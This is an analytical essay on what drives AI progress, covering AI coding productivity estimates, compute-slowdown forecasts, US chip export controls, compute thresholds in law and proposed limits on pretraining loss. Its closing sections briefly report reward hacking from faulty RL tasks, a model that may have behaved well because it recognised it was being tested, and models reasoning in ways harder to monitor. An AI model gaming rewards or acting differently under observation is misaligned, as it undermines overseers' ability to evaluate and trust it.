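The formula assumes a particular answer to how easily more code can make up for a lack of other work. The result turns out to depend very little on that answer. In Kwa's more general model, σ measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other, and g is how much faster AI makes coding:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

| σ | How much faster coding must be (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher productivity (U) |
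|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

When extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less of their time coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. When extra code is very useful, they spend more time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough to produce eight times as much. The two effects nearly cancel out when M is close to 8.

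The calculation still treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to one from before AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful output has grown 4.4-fold, not eightfold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and gets a productivity gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times. Researchers may also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, or use AI more than is useful because they enjoy it. After considering all this, Kwa still thinks the gain is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

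Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush accepts that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value. Useful code would then have grown only about 2.7-fold, and Kwa's basic formula would give a productivity gain of about 1.6-fold. They disagree mainly about the quality of the code, which Anthropic could investigate.

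Estimating the work in each code change instead of counting its lines would partly solve the problem. In a study of 41 software contributors, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate the hours of work each change represented. The models' estimates ranked the changes very similarly, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The method is therefore better for tracking growth than for measuring output at any one time.

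More productive researchers also don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research needs compute as well. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research grows roughly as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Applying both formulas to Anthropic's figures for code per person gives the effect of AI coding tools alone:

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Researcher productivity | Pace of research with compute unchanged |
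|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

By this estimate, AI coding tools could explain most of a doubling by mid-2026 but only a small part of one in late 2025. New research also takes months to reach a finished model. This supports METR's view that other causes were important at first, and fits dprkay's guess that AI assistance became important only later. The estimate is too high if much of the new code is unnecessary, and too low if AI also helps with planning and analysis.

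In March 2026, Anthropic's employees reported a median fourfold increase in their own output. These reports don't settle what caused the recent speed-ups, because people are poor judges of changes in their own output, as METR's trial with experienced developers showed. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and for the wording and coarseness of its questions.

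### What would separate the explanations?

The cause of the speed-ups affects what forecasters should expect next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what each possible cause would imply for the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace while compute grew no faster than before, a shortage of compute for experiments can't yet be severely limiting progress. If progress sped up because RL had made improvements easier to find, a given amount of research now produces larger gains. Davidson finds that either explanation makes accelerating progress somewhat more likely. But a one-time gain from larger models or delayed pretraining would give forecasters little evidence about whether the loop is getting stronger.

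The companies already have some of the necessary data. Anthropic could publish the compute and starting date of each large training run, which would show whether Mythos was unusually large for its time. Each company could also publish its RL compute for each quarter. If Anthropic's rose sharply just before its models began improving faster, as OpenAI's presumably did in 2024, nostalgebraist's explanation would be much stronger.

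Developers could also separate the causes by experiment. Anthropic could take a base model from early 2025, train it with its current RL methods and test it with a fixed limit on answer length. The main cause would be better RL if the old base model gained most of the points that newer models have, and pretraining if it gained few. Repeating the test with a longer limit would show how much of the gain depends on computation at the time of use. The same comparison at OpenAI would test METR's explanation for why loss and benchmark scores have diverged.

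None of these experiments would show how much AI helped to develop the new methods. To measure this, a company could give its latest model to randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others, and compare how much each team reduced the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Teams would need equal compute for their experiments, and the company would have to stop them from sharing results until the trial ended. A company with close competitors might not want to withhold the model from half of its researchers. It could still compare teams that adopted AI agents at different times, though early adopters may have been faster to begin with.

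## What happens when an indicator is restricted?

Restricting an indicator from outside is the most direct way to test whether it also drives progress. If a government limits training compute and capability grows more slowly as a result, compute is a driver. The closest thing to such a test is the US restriction on selling AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have had several ways around it. Forecasts of how a general compute slowdown would affect progress therefore still depend on modelling.

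### A forecast of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay growth in METR's time horizon. They start by observing that the time horizon grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did OpenAI's compute for research and development, which includes training runs and experiments.

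They then make two assumptions. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. And algorithmic efficiency improves according to a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β.

E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Human researchers don't appear in the equation.

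A can grow at a steady rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that A gets close to this rate within months, because compute is growing so quickly. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate *g*, then

growth rate of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where ε is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Since the time horizon and compute both grew steadily in the past, they infer that ε was constant, and they assume it will stay so. Everything except *g* is then fixed, and halving *g* halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are rates on a logarithmic scale, so halving fourfold yearly growth gives twofold growth, and a time horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14.

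The forecast requires only the past ratio of the two growth rates and a path for future compute. That path comes from OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Predicted delay compared with extending the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
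| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. If a milestone is *T* years away on the old trend, and growth falls to a fraction *f* of its old rate after *s* years, the delay is

(T − s) × (1/f − 1).

If growth halves three years from now, a milestone four years away arrives one year late, and a milestone seven years away arrives four years late.

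### The assumption that carries the result

Like the analyst who credited compute with all 12 points of yearly progress, Whitfill and colleagues attribute all progress to compute. Better algorithms may account for half or more of it, but in their model those algorithms come entirely from compute. As in the analyst's case, past trends can't confirm this.

A calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that compute has been growing fourfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, so effective compute grows 14-fold. Compute growth then falls to twofold a year:

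| What happens to algorithmic progress | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3.5-fold | 14-fold | 7 months |
| It depends only on experimental compute | 1.9-fold | 3.7-fold | 14 months |
| It continues as before | 3.5-fold | 7-fold | 9.5 months |
| AI researchers double its yearly factor | 7-fold | 14-fold | 7 months |

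The last row is a mild version of a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules this out by assumption, and that the assumption is contestable.

Another version of the model includes human researchers. With labour contributing about two-thirds of research effort, halving compute growth still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. Labour added little because training compute still acts directly on capability in this version and OpenAI's staff was growing only 1.6-fold a year, though AI labour could grow far faster.

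Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same methods but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute, and a single slope fitted both families well. Because these comparisons hold algorithms fixed, they can't show whether a shortage of compute would slow the discovery of better ones. The line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and when the researchers allowed for this, their estimate of the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

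*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers more direct evidence on the disputed assumption. Barnett listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight older chips.

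Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This suggests that Whitfill and colleagues overstate the dependence on experimental compute, but by how much is unclear, because published papers omit failed experiments and often omit the compute-intensive work of checking that a method still helps at scale. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that a few methods accounted for most of the gain.

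Among the experiments in Barnett's list that used a significant amount of compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation would need about 10^24 operations by 2028, and a strict limit on compute would exclude more innovations. But researchers with more chips may run larger experiments than they need, so the rise doesn't prove that research now requires more compute.

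METR's assessment of Anthropic is also a reason to doubt a strictly proportional model, in which capability speeds up only if compute growth does. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's recent speed-up. But the model covers experimental compute as well, so this is weak evidence against it until Anthropic publishes how its experimental compute has grown.

### Chip export controls as a natural experiment

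The US has changed its restrictions on chip sales to China several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences for the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which have slower connections between chips. |
| October 2023 | The US extends the controls to the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20. |
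| April 2025 | The US requires licences for the H20 as well, but allows sales again within months. |
| January 2026 | The US begins to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. |
| November 2026 | The US requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. |

The gap between the best US and Chinese models didn't obviously widen in the first years of the controls. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the best US model led the best Chinese one by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at the end of 2023, and by 0.3 points a year later. These scores exaggerate the change because the leading models were by then close to the maximum score. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less affected by this problem, Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed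 US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

A large disadvantage in compute can produce only a short delay when the whole field is moving fast, so a short delay doesn't show that compute matters little. If effective compute at the leading companies grows 14-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a company with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute is only about ten months behind. The delay stays constant as long as the company's compute grows at the same rate as its competitors'. If its compute grew twofold a year while theirs grew fourfold, it would fall about three months further behind every year. The growth of Chinese companies' compute is therefore more informative than the size of the gap at any one time, but outsiders have only rough estimates of that growth.

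The controls are also an imperfect natural experiment because the US introduced them partly in response to Chinese progress. If officials tighten the rules whenever Chinese companies catch up, strict rules will tend to coincide with a small gap even if they slow those companies down.

Four other things make the effect of compute hard to measure. The first two weaken the restriction, and the other two help Chinese companies get more from the chips they have.

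The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to tell how much the export controls reduced China's compute.

Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. The November 2026 rule, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is meant to close this route.

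**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the benefit of the other developer's compute. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

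**Better methods.** DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia could legally sell these to China until the 2023 change, so V3 provides little evidence about the effect of the stricter rule. DeepSeek's engineers wrote code to work around the chips' slow connections. Barnett expects export controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because they already have enough hardware for the experiments. He also suggests that scarcity would push researchers towards methods that need less compute.

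Distillation alone could hide a large effect. In the earlier example, a company with a tenth of the compute was about ten months behind. If distillation cut the compute that company needed by two-thirds, it would be about five and a half months behind. A company with three-tenths of its competitors' compute and no distillation would have almost the same delay, so an observer couldn't tell the two cases apart from the gap alone.

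An analyst can use the gap to estimate the combined effect of the policy, including smuggling and everything companies did to adapt. That estimate helps a government decide whether to keep the policy, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if compute growth slowed everywhere, because Chinese companies could then no longer learn from foreign competitors with more chips.

### The November 2026 rule and Moonshot

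The new rule could be a cleaner test than the earlier ones, because it starts on a definite date, 19 November, and should most affect companies that rent computing abroad. One such company is Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing entirely.

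This is a causal forecast from people who presumably know how the company uses its chips. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast. But the company might release fewer models and make each one better, which would reduce the slowdown. The sources may also have had reasons to overstate or understate the rule's damage, and Moonshot may not lose all its access.

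An analyst could compare Chinese companies that relied heavily on rented foreign computing with companies that mostly used chips inside China, before and after the rule. If the first group's capability scores began to rise more slowly and the second group's didn't, lost compute would be a likely cause. The main difficulty is that US companies and agencies are trying to stop distillation at the same time, so the comparison would mix the two effects unless both groups had depended equally on distillation. The rule's effects will also take months to appear in new models.

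### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing a systemic risk.

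US federal law has no equivalent. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now use the same figure to define frontier models. California counts compute from pretraining and from later training, including reinforcement learning (RL).

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers can estimate a model's compute before training it, but can test its capabilities only afterwards. The calculation takes little effort, and a high threshold exempts small companies and most university researchers. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that regulators should examine by other means.

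A compute threshold can work as a filter even if compute isn't a driver, as long as compute is a good enough indicator that few dangerous models fall below the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that it was becoming doubtful whether compute was still that good an indicator, because lawmakers had assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI just as companies were turning to reasoning models.

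Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations is a more serious problem for the US thresholds. Some of those models advanced the frontier, so the thresholds would miss the kind of model they were meant to catch. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above that level, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

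The practical effect may be smaller for now. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded 10^26 operations, and one such model makes a company a frontier developer under California's law. The company must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but a smaller model could still escape the duties that apply to each new frontier model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers many models that the US thresholds miss.

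Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the US figure to 10^25. This would help only temporarily. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years. At the sixfold yearly reduction that Ho and colleagues estimated, it will take about 15 months to reach that point. A legislature could make the threshold fall automatically every year, but the threshold would cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and regulators would need another way to exempt them.

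The disclosure matters more for treaties that would use compute to restrict AI than for rules that use it to select models for review. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal for developers to publish their algorithms and for governments to monitor every computer cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, governments would have to monitor smaller clusters, and a secret project would be easier to hide.

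Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations, which is hard to do secretly. But if his figures are right, a fixed limit would become much less effective with each such improvement.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

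Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers track pretraining loss instead. He argues that most AI techniques only make use of the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text, so measuring how well it predicts should show the underlying progress. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

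Loss has some advantages over compute as a quantity to limit. It reflects better algorithms and data as well as larger training runs, so a developer can't get around the limit by becoming more efficient. It also doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before the RL stage, when a model may first become dangerous. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls it "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

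Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't register what RL adds. He compared the losses that OpenAI published with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

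These figures don't show that pretraining is unimportant, because GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o without being trained to reason. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most. A regulator who wants to keep capability below some level needs to know the most a model can do.

His second objection applies Goodhart's law. As 机器之心 explains, a developer could worsen the measured loss without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how training winds down or using a different training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing. It would lose more by making a finished model look less capable, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its test results.

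Developers could comply with a limit on pretraining loss by raising the measured loss without making the model less capable, so the limit would slow progress only if they complied by pretraining less effectively. Developers also measure loss on different texts, so a common numerical limit would need a common test.

### Would a loss limit make AI safer?

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards RL. They could take a smaller base model and train it much more heavily with rewards, or move some ordinary text prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI made a similar shift without any limit when it built GPT-5, by concentrating on later training of a smaller model.

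He thinks this could make models less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developer didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of RL tasks, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Kaplan also published misalignment scores for four models that went through later training at the same time. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

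If better pretraining caused that improvement, restricting it would give up a real benefit. But the evidence comes from only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. Better pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that developers can also use the stronger models as monitors.

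A limit can slow progress even if developers find partial substitutes. Suppose pretraining and RL each add 6 points of capability a year (these figures are invented). A limit stops all the gains from pretraining, and the developer moves its staff and chips to RL, which then adds 9 points. Progress falls from 12 points a year to 9. Progress would stay at 12 only if RL could make up the full 6 points. That seems unlikely for long, since RL starts from what the base model has learned, but nobody has measured how far a developer could go with a fixed base model.

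The speed of progress also affects how soon a limit would matter. The best OpenAI model in the published series has a loss of 0.732. At the rate Cotra and Denain estimated for the period since February 2026, OpenAI would reach a limit of 0.70 in about two and a half months. At the earlier rate, it would take about a year and a half. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that developers waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. Once the limit was relaxed, they might advance very quickly and recover some of the delay.

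Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a limit with fewer gaps. They would restrict the compute that companies use for any work that improves capabilities, so companies couldn't avoid the limit by moving from pretraining to RL. They accept that no definition can identify such work perfectly, and would rather restrict some harmless activities than miss some that speed up progress. They treat work that needs little compute as negligible. Barnett's list gives some reason to question that, because a quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations to develop, although many of these did need access to a lot of chips.

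Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on general capability would cover gains from every source, including RL and better algorithms. But a developer can measure general capability only after most of the training is complete, when staff may already want to use the model for research. For this reason, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop more capable AI, so that evaluators have time to test it first.
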